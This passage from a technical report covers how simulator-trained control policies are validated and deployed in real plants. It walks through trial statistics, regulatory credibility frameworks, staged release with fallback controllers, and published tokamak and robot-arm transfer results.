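Only the real system can show how much better the policy is. Suppose engineers hope for a yield gain of 2 points, and yields vary from batch to batch with a standard deviation of 3. They accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none and want an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of 2 points. The number of batches needed for each controller is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² ÷ 2² ≈ 35.3

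where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. Rounding up gives 36 batches per controller, or 72 in total. At ten days a batch in one reactor, the comparison takes 720 days, about two years. A gain of 1 point would take four times as long to detect.

Comparing the new policy with the old controller's past average would need only about 18 new batches, or six months. But raw materials, equipment and staff may have changed since then, and any improvement from those changes would look like an effect of the policy.

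Pairing batches is a safer way to save time. Engineers split each delivery of raw material between two consecutive batches and toss a coin to decide which controller runs first. The number of pairs needed is about 35.3 × (1 − r), where r is the correlation between the yields within a pair, so pairing saves no time if r is zero. If r is 0.5, 18 pairs are enough and the comparison takes 360 days.

A sequential design lets engineers stop early. Testing at the 5% level both halfway through and at the end raises the risk of a false alarm to about 8%, so a standard remedy is to require a test statistic above 2.18 instead of 1.96 in both tests. The planned maximum then rises to 40 batches per controller. If the new policy has a real gain of 2 points, the trial has about a 47% chance of ending at 20 batches per controller, and the average is about 31, or 620 days. The engineers can also stop halfway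 if the new policy is behind. This ends half of all trials of a policy that is no better than the old one, and fewer than 2% of trials of one with a 2-point gain.

These designs provide little information about rare failures. If 36 batches run without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as 8% per batch (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 accident-free batches, or more than eight years in one reactor. Protection against rare failures therefore has to come mainly from limits on the policy and from a controller that can take over.

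### Credibility frameworks

Several organizations have published procedures for deciding whether a model is good enough for a particular use. Only some of these procedures cover learned models, and none sets a pass mark for a policy trained in a simulator.

*Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), known as V&V 40, is the most influential standard for medical devices. Published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), it calls for evidence in proportion to the *model risk*, which combines the model's influence on a decision, relative to other evidence, with the harm that a wrong decision would do. Developers then set a level of rigour for each aspect of the evidence. For example, the number of samples in a validation experiment could range from one to a statistically meaningful number. ASME wrote V&V 40 for physics-based models,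 so it suits a reactor simulator better than the neural network trained in that simulator.

The 2018 edition is still current, although ASME now calls the standard VVUQ 40. In 2026, ASME added a worked example about part of an artificial knee. ASME's *Guide to a Model Life Cycle Approach* (2026) is more relevant to factories. It covers a manufacturing model from its requirements to its retirement, including maintenance while the model is in use. The portfolio that ASME (2026) published in March contains no standard specifically for machine learning.

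The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) builds on V&V 40. Its nine steps start with stating the question, the model's role in answering it and the model risk. In a 2024 webinar, Pras Pathmanathan of the FDA explained that V&V 40 implicitly assumes validation by controlled bench tests, so the guidance adds other kinds of evidence, such as comparisons with clinical data or with a whole population of patients. The guidance excludes standalone machine-learning models, and in a hybrid model it covers only the part based on physical or biological laws.

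FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a nonbinding draft, covers learned models used to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. Its seven steps keep the risk assessment from V&V 40 and add a description of the model, its training data and its evaluation. The data should represent the patients or manufacturing process concerned, so a developer who trained a policy in simulation would presumably have to justify the simulator. The draft's two worked examples are a model that predicts which patients need monitoring and a camera system that checks how full vials are, neither of which is a controller whose actions change what it observes next.

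In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency issued ten joint principles for AI in drug development. *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes them as taking a risk-based approach over a product's whole life.

The National Academies' 2024 report on digital twins recommends verification, validation and uncertainty quantification throughout a twin's life, because the physical system, the data and the decisions all change. It covers both machine-learned and mechanistic models. But it is mainly advice for research funders, so it has no checklist for approving a policy.

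An approver can still borrow the idea of model risk. A policy that only advises an operator has less influence than one that controls the valves, although a mistake could do the same damage in both cases. In the FDA's vial example, a wrong fill volume would have serious consequences, but the draft rates the overall risk as medium because staff also measure a sample from every batch. A policy should therefore have to pass stricter tests each time it is given more authority.

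### Staged release

A plant can increase the policy's authority in four stages, with the conditions for each written down in advance:

| Stage | What the policy does | Move up if | Move back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Proposes actions that nobody carries out | Proposals stay within plant limits, including during real faults | The policy is already at the lowest stage, so withdraw it |
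| Advice | Recommends actions to operators | A randomized comparison shows no loss | Operators reject more advice than agreed, or rejected advice proves dangerous |
| Bounded control | Acts within narrow limits, with a fallback ready | The promised gain appears and every test of the fallback succeeds | The process crosses a limit, or the fallback fails |
| Wider authority | Acts within limits that engineers widen one at a time | Predictions hold at each new limit | Prediction errors grow, or the plant changes |

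Silent running catches broken sensor connections, wrong units and absurd proposals at little risk. It can't show what the proposals would have done, because the old controller still runs the plant and keeps it in familiar states. If the policy would have moved the reactor to 353 kelvin but the old controller holds it at 350, the policy receives only readings taken at 350 kelvin.

During the advice stage, operators tend to follow the advice they already agree with. Comparing batches where they followed it with those where they didn't would be misleading, so the plant should choose at random which batches receive advice. This stage suits an hourly feeding decision in a fermentation, which operators have time to review. They can't review a coolant setting every six seconds, so the reactor's policy could recommend a target temperature and let the existing controller set the coolant.

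Drug manufacturers may have to stay at this stage. According to National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), a senior FDA official said that an expert from a firm's quality unit must clear any output from an AI agent before anyone acts on it. Taken literally, this requirement rules out automatic control. However, the warning letter that preceded the statement concerned documents written with AI, and the FDA has not made clear how much review a well-validated system needs.

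Under bounded control, the fallback has to take over while it can still keep the process within its limits. Suppose detecting a problem and switching controllers takes 12 seconds. In the fastest plausible version of the cooled reactor, a deviation roughly doubles in that time. Keeping the temperature within 5 kelvin of its target therefore requires triggering the switch at a deviation of about 2.4 kelvin, or earlier if the policy is pushing the temperature away from the target. Engineers should test the switch regularly by making the policy give bad commands, and the fallback shouldn't depend on the same sensor or computer as the policy.

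Moving a policy back a stage should require less evidence than moving it up. A crossed safety limit should return control to the fallback immediately, before anyone has found the cause. Yield is noisier, so one bad batch is weak evidence that the policy is worse. If the yield of a single batch has a standard deviation of 3 points, the average of four batches has a standard deviation of 1.5. A rule that moves the policy back when this average is 3 points below the old controller's would also move back an equally good policy in about 2% of four-batch checks. If the policy is 3 points worse, the rule has a 50% chance of catching it at the first check.

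A retrained policy is a new policy, so it should normally start again at silent running. The FDA allows a faster route for medical devices. R&D World's *Bridging the gap between AI innovation and compliance* reports that guidance finalized in August 2025 lets manufacturers get planned changes to an algorithm approved in advance. Their plan must describe the changes, how they will be made and their likely impact. A plant could similarly agree that a policy with a small correction to the feed rate only has to repeat the simulator tests and a week of silent running, while a policy with a new reward or a larger network has to repeat every stage.

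## What happened when policies left the simulator

Fusion researchers have run simulator-trained policies on at least three tokamaks (magnetic fusion machines). Each experiment on these machines, called a *discharge*, lasts at most several seconds, but machine time is scarce. Roboticists have also moved policies from digital twins to real arms in workshops and laboratories. Some of these policies learned entirely from physics simulators, some from models fitted to a machine's records, and some finished learning on the real equipment.

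### Plasma control learned entirely in simulation

Tall, narrow plasmas hold their heat better than round ones, but they are unstable. If such a plasma drifts up or down by a millimetre, the displacement grows until a controller corrects it or the plasma hits the wall. A small deviation from 350 kelvin in the cooled reactor grows in much the same way, but far more slowly.

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained policies for TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. Their simulator calculates the currents in the coils and the vessel, then finds the plasma shape in which magnetic force balances pressure. It does not model how heat moves through the plasma. The policy reads about 90 magnetic measurements and sets the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. The team ran up to 5,000 copies of the simulator in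 parallel, and training usually took one to three days.

The team trained the policy entirely in simulation, but used data from earlier real discharges to set the sensors' noise and delay, the starting states, and the ranges over which it randomized the plasma's pressure, resistance and current profile. It also ended training episodes that reached conditions the simulator was known to represent badly.

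On the real machine, a conventional controller created the plasma and handed control to the policy at a preset moment. In the first test, the policy then controlled the rest of the discharge, which lasted nearly a second. It raised the current, stretched the plasma, moved it 10 centimetres and shut it down. The typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in current and 0.75 centimetres in shape, well within the team's targets of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. The team inferred the shape afterwards from magnetic measurements, with a method typically accurate to about 1 centimetre, so the true shape error could be somewhat larger or smaller.

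Other policies produced four more complicated shapes, with typical errors between 0.65 and 1.6 centimetres. Another held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. In the most elongated plasma, displacements grew at a rate of more than 1,400 per second, or about 15% between actions. In the cooled reactor, where steps last six seconds, a deviation grows by about 33% between actions. A fast process is therefore not necessarily hard to control if the sensors and the policy are fast enough.

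These tests compared the policies with target values, not with TCV's conventional controller, so they show that the policies worked but not that they controlled the plasma better. Degrave and colleagues claim that their approach reduces design work. A new plasma shape needs a new reward and a few days of computing, whereas the conventional approach requires engineers to redesign several interacting controllers. The team thinks existing methods could probably also have stabilized the two plasmas, but only with a great deal of effort.

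*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) used a similar approach on DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. Its simulator, NSFsim, also calculates the plasma's temperature. The policies worked from their first discharge without tuning on the machine, but an early version had a clear weakness.

The early policies trained on plasmas that cooled during every run, because the simulator left out external heating. In a test, one of these policies controlled a strongly heated plasma for three seconds. It kept the centre in place but let the outer edge move significantly closer to the wall. For the next version, the team held each simulated plasma's temperature constant during a run and varied it between runs. The new policies kept the shape within 1.5 centimetres of its target and the centre within 1 centimetre,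 and changes in heating had no visible effect on the plasma's position. The team had also changed the reference discharge and the number of sensors, so the treatment of heating may not account for the whole improvement.

The team's error statistics cover 11 discharges, but only the last 100 milliseconds of each policy's time in control, so they leave out any disturbance when the policy took over. "Without tuning" means only that the policies' weights were not adjusted on the tokamak. The two versions ran in separate sessions, so the developers could still learn from the first before the second.

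*Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) also uses NSFsim, to train a policy that works when sensors are missing. It compares the policy with DIII-D's conventional controller in a second simulator, GSevolve, which connects to the tokamak's own control system. Tests on the tokamak follow, but the comparison in GSevolve can't replace one on the machine.

Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, compared a policy with a conventional controller on real plasma. The company ENN built EXL-50U, which is in China. The team reconstructed past discharges in simulation, trained a PPO policy on one of them for 100,000 steps and froze it. The policy controlled only the plasma's height. In each of seven discharges, the usual PID controller ran for 100 milliseconds and the policy ran for the next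 100. Both typically kept the average error between 1 and 5 millimetres, and the policy used less voltage in all seven.

If the two controllers needed the same voltage, one of them would still come out lower in all seven discharges about 1.6% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the test order could explain the difference, because the policy always ran second, after the PID controller had spent 100 milliseconds settling the plasma. Randomizing the order would have removed this doubt. The reward measured only whether the plasma moved closer to its target height, so the lower voltage was a by-product of training.

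The seven scored periods add up to 0.7 seconds of control. In one of these discharges, the policy kept controlling the plasma for another 100 milliseconds while the plasma current fell, and the plasma drifted off target and oscillated more. Xing and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the model and the machine, and expect the policy will need to adapt to such changes.

The trial also can't show whether the policy prevents the failures that prompted the work. In an earlier series of 251 discharges on EXL-50U, 95 ended in a *disruption*, a sudden loss of the plasma, and vertical displacement caused 77% of those. It would take about 85 complete discharges with each controller to detect a drop in the disruption rate from 38% to 19%.

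### Plasma control learned from past discharges

Physics simulators model the shape of a plasma well, but they are often too slow or inaccurate to model what happens inside it. One example is *tearing*, in which the nested magnetic surfaces that hold the plasma break and let heat escape, often leading to a disruption.

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained policies for DIII-D on a learned model that predicts the plasma's pressure and its risk of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead. The policy sets the power of the heating beams and one feature of the plasma's shape. Its reward is

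pressure, if the predicted risk is below k

k − predicted risk, otherwise

If the risk threshold k is 0.5 and the pressure is 2 on the scale that fusion researchers use, the reward is 2 when the risk is 0.49 and −0.01 when it is 0.51. Slightly exceeding the threshold therefore removes the entire reward for high pressure.

The team reported one discharge for each of three values of k and two under conventional control. One conventional discharge had a target pressure of 2.3, and its plasma tore after 2.6 seconds and disrupted half a second later. The other had a target of 1.7 and stayed stable. With k at 0.5, the policy kept the plasma stable until the planned end and achieved more pressure over time than the stable conventional discharge. The discharge with k at 0.7 also lasted to the end, but the most cautious policy, with k at 0.2, failed.

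That policy had kept the predicted risk below 0.2 for five seconds when a large instability appeared. The model predicted the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the policy tried to cut the beam power further. But the beams were already at the minimum engineers had set to keep the plasma in its high-confinement state, and the training environment did not include this minimum. A low threshold made the fault worse because it led the policy to reduce power often and so reach the minimum.

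Some of the evidence for the successful policies is circular, because the claim that the tearing risk stayed below 0.5 relies on the same model that supplied the reward. Observations of whether the plasma tore are independent of that model, but they come from only three discharges.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to control how fast the plasma in the DIII-D tokamak rotates at every distance from its centre. Conventional controllers do not solve this problem, and operators usually control the average speed instead. The team trained 25 neural networks on about 18,000 past discharges of roughly four seconds each, a total of 20 hours of plasma from more than a decade of operation. Each simulated run used one of the 25 networks, so the policy had to work with all of them.

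Sonker and colleagues compared 13 learning methods in simulation. Ordinary PPO had the lowest error, at 29.5, compared with 36.5 for a method that imitated past operation and 84.6 for MOPO, which penalizes uncertainty. They concluded that such penalties made policies too cautious for this problem. However, they scored every method on the same networks in which PPO had trained, so a policy that exploited errors in those networks could also have scored well.

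The team reports one discharge on the real machine. When the target changed, the policy adjusted the heating beams and gas supply in physically sensible directions, and the plasma's rotation followed. But the rotation stayed off target by a persistent amount, and near the end of the discharge it jumped at the plasma's core for reasons the team couldn't identify. The policy tracked its target noticeably better in a simulation of the same experiment.

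The team mainly blames the sensor signals. The networks learned from smooth rotation profiles that software had fitted after each discharge, but the machine could supply only noisy estimates in real time. Adding random noise during training did not close the gap. The networks also left out delays in the heating equipment, so the policy had not trained with them, and some of that equipment malfunctioned on the day.

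### Robots that finish learning on site

A robot arm can repeat a task every minute or so and usually does little damage when it fails, so developers can let it keep learning on the real equipment. *TwinBridge* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) did this for five laboratory tasks: picking up a centrifuge tube, removing the lid of a Petri dish, loading a tube into a centrifuge, attaching a pipette tip and pipetting. Its digital twins combine a physics simulator with realistic images of the actual workspace.

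Each twin supplies a starting policy and a source of rewards. The simulator tracks exactly when the gripper has secured a tube, so it can label its own images with the robot's progress. A neural network trained on these images and a small set of labelled real ones learns to recognize the same milestones through a camera. A record of past progress keeps the robot from earning a second reward by pulling a tube out and pushing it back to the same depth.

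The robot then practised each task on real equipment for up to 25 minutes, during which a person could take over its movements. The table shows how many of the last ten attempts at each task succeeded without human help.

| Set-up | Successes in 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Starting policy and rewards from the twin | 49 |
| Rewards from the twin only | 46 |
| The same learning framework with neither | 22 |
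| Learning from human corrections only | 38 |

The twin's rewards affected the final result more than its starting policy did. The three extra successes from the starting policy could easily be luck, but the policy did save time. For example, the robot reached an 80% success rate at picking up tubes after 3.9 minutes instead of 9.2. A simulator can therefore be useful in a real trial even if the policy trained in it is not.

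Ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. Even a 98% success rate per step would be too low for long protocols, since only 13% of runs with 100 pipetting steps would finish without a mistake.

### Missing and incomplete trials

Some papers claim a successful transfer without enough evidence to check it. In *Digital Twin Synchronization*, Ali, Giri and colleagues (2025) trained policies for a robot arm intended for 3D printing and write that the policies transfer "smoothly and reliably" to hardware. Their evidence is a 16-second sequence of pictures in which the real arm and its virtual copy hold matching poses, and a delay of about 20 milliseconds between the two. They give no success rate, number of runs or baseline. The virtual arm's movements also drove the real one, so the pictures mainly show that the data link works, and they would show the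 same thing if the movement had been programmed by hand.

Other projects stop before running the policy on hardware. Tubeuf, Birkelbach and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing the Flexibility of Hydropower with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for a pumped-storage power station, which pumps water uphill when electricity is plentiful and generates power from it later. Before the pump starts, compressed air has to push the water away from the pump's rotating wheel. The policy decides every second whether to blow in air. In simulation, it cleared the water as fast as a simple controller with two water-level limits and switched the air valve less often.

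Tubeuf and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting the simple controller's two limits would have achieved the same result. They meant the exercise as a proof of concept and left the transfer to a test rig for future work. At the time, they knew of no one who had deployed reinforcement learning on critical infrastructure such as hydropower.

When a paper reports only simulation results, the team may never have tried the policy on the real system, or may have tried and failed. Readers can't tell which unless the team says so. Suppose 20 teams run hardware tests of policies that are no better than the existing controllers, and each policy has an even chance of looking better over a handful of runs. If only the teams with favorable results publish them, the literature will contain about ten successes and no failures.

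Selection can also happen within a paper. Xing and colleagues say that the policy was stable in more than ten discharges, but they give comparison figures for only seven, which they call representative. The developers also measured their own results in all the trials above. The share of published trials that succeeded therefore probably overstates how often transfer works, though none of this shows that the results are wrong.

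The failures that Seo's and Sonker's teams published are more useful than another success would have been, because each revealed something missing from the training environment. One lacked a minimum beam power, and the other lacked realistic sensor signals. Engineers could have found both gaps without running a discharge, by comparing every input and output in the simulator with its counterpart in the plant.

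### Conditions for success

| Trial | Training | Real runs with reported results | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degrave and colleagues | Physics simulator | Several discharges, up to about 1 second of control each | Target values | Small errors in all shapes |
| Subbotin and colleagues | Physics simulator | 11 discharges, last 100 ms of each | Target shape | Usually within about 1.2 cm for the better-documented policy |
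| Xing and colleagues | Simulator reconstructed from a past discharge | 7 periods of 100 ms | PID control in the same discharge | Similar accuracy, less voltage |
| Seo and colleagues | Learned model | 3 discharges | 2 conventional discharges | 2 stable, 1 failed |
| Sonker and colleagues | 25 networks fitted to about 18,000 discharges | 1 discharge | Target values | Followed changes, with a persistent error |
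| *TwinBridge* | Digital twin, then up to 25 minutes of real practice per task | 50 attempts | Other learning methods | 49 successes |

In the tokamak trials, measurements arrive many times a second, the equipment limits what the policy can do, and a conventional controller creates the plasma before the policy takes over. Sonker's trial had all of these advantages too, so they are not enough to ensure a good result.

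In trials on DIII-D, Subbotin's policies controlled the plasma's shape accurately, while Sonker's policy controlled its rotation with a lasting error. The machine's hardware and safety rules are unlikely to explain the difference, since both ran on it. Sonker and colleagues point out that plasma shape dynamics are relatively well understood and easier to simulate. Subbotin's policies also used raw magnetic signals, for which the simulator could add realistic noise, whereas Sonker's depended on a real-time estimate that differed from the training data. The comparison can't separate these two causes, and rotation may simply be harder to control.

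Fusion researchers can also tolerate failure. EXL-50U lost 38% of its discharges to disruptions in the earlier series, so it is not unusual for a policy to lose the plasma there. A chemical plant that lost the same share of its batches would go out of business. Disruptions will also be more serious in larger tokamaks. Seo and colleagues warn that even a few could do irreversible damage inside ITER, the international tokamak now under construction.

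### Why living systems are a harder test

The *TwinBridge* robot works in a biology laboratory, but its tasks do not depend on how cells respond. It moves rigid objects that a camera can see, and it can detect within seconds whether it has succeeded. Its results are evidence about robotics, but weak evidence about whether a policy trained on a simulated culture would work on a living one.

Worse simulators, slower measurements and stricter rules could all make transfer harder in biology. The DIII-D trials are consistent with worse simulators being a cause. The policy for the less well understood process did worse, even though it worked in steps of only 20 milliseconds and no medical regulator was involved. Models of living cultures are even weaker and may leave out a whole population of cells.

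Slow measurement probably matters at least as much. On DIII-D, Subbotin's policy acts 4,000 times a second and receives new magnetic readings each time. If the policy has a fault, the team may see it in one discharge and correct it for the next session. In the penicillin plant, lab results for the product arrive only twice a day, and a small change in yield takes years to detect. Slow measurement also keeps the simulator inaccurate, because engineers have little data with which to correct it.

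Strict rules seem to explain less of the gap. The FDA has permitted a human trial of an artificial pancreas algorithm based on simulated tests alone. Requiring experts to approve every AI output could prevent full automation in drug manufacturing, but manufacturers could still test a policy's advice on living cultures. They would also still have to deal with weak models and slow measurements.

Language models trained on cell simulators can be tested similarly in the laboratory. The published scores of rbio1 measure how well its answers match the results of existing experiments. A stronger test would be to have the model predict which untested gene pairs will show an effect, and then run the experiments. At the accuracy implied by those scores, about 11 of every 20 effects it predicted would be real, compared with about 3 of every 20 for pairs chosen at random. A laboratory could detect a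 difference that large with a few dozen tests. The test should also include pairs chosen by a simple statistical predictor, because beating random choice is easy.

### After launch

The tokamak policies ran for seconds and the laboratory robot for minutes, so these trials provide no evidence about wear over months or years. They show how easily a policy's operating conditions can change, however. DIII-D's operators can't reproduce a discharge from years ago by replaying its commands, because the machine has been upgraded several times. Sonker and colleagues trained on data from the whole period and suspect that their 25 networks captured only part of these changes. Each of Subbotin's policies works with only one arrangement of the panel that connects DIII-D's coils, and operators sometimes rewire the panel between discharges.

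A good controller can hide gradual wear. Suppose deposits slowly reduce heat transfer through the cooled reactor's jacket. The policy compensates with colder coolant and keeps the reactor at 350 kelvin, which makes its performance look perfect:

| Loss of heat transfer | Coolant needed at 350 K |
|---|---|
| None | 300.0 K |
| 10% | 294.4 K |
| 20% | 287.5 K |
| 23% | 285 K, the coldest available |

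No policy can hold the reactor at 350 kelvin once the loss exceeds 23%. Well before that, the policy has little cooling left to correct a disturbance. Engineers should therefore monitor the policy's actions as well as its results. An alarm set at a coolant temperature of 297 kelvin would go off after a loss of about 6%. A change in the feed could trigger the same alarm, so engineers would need to find the cause before updating the simulator and retraining the policy.

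Sun, Van and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility*, automate part of this cycle for a robot arm that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A camera keeps the digital twin's layout current, and the virtual arm tries each task one or two seconds before the real one. If the virtual arm fails, an operator demonstrates the movement in virtual reality and training resumes in the twin. The real arm doesn't move until the virtual one succeeds.

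The operator's demonstrations don't have to be good. When the demonstrations never reached the target, the retrained policies still succeeded in 83 to 100% of evaluation runs on average, compared with 0 to 17% for two methods that train the policy to imitate the operator directly. But the system detects only changes that appear in the twin. A camera can show that someone has moved a box, but not that a gearbox is worn or that deposits have built up inside a reactor jacket. The virtual arm would still complete its task, and the fault would appear only on the real arm.

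Living cultures can change too fast for this kind of repair. In the earlier example, cells that no longer make the product grow to half of the culture by the end of a 230-hour batch. Suppose the laboratory measures output every 12 hours, takes four hours to report it, and can detect a 10% fall in output per cell. It would detect the fall after about 172 hours, when unproductive cells make up 15% of the culture. Engineers could hardly update the simulator, retrain the policy and test it again in the remaining 58 hours. The policy would already have to be able to handle such a culture, or an operator would have to end the batch early.
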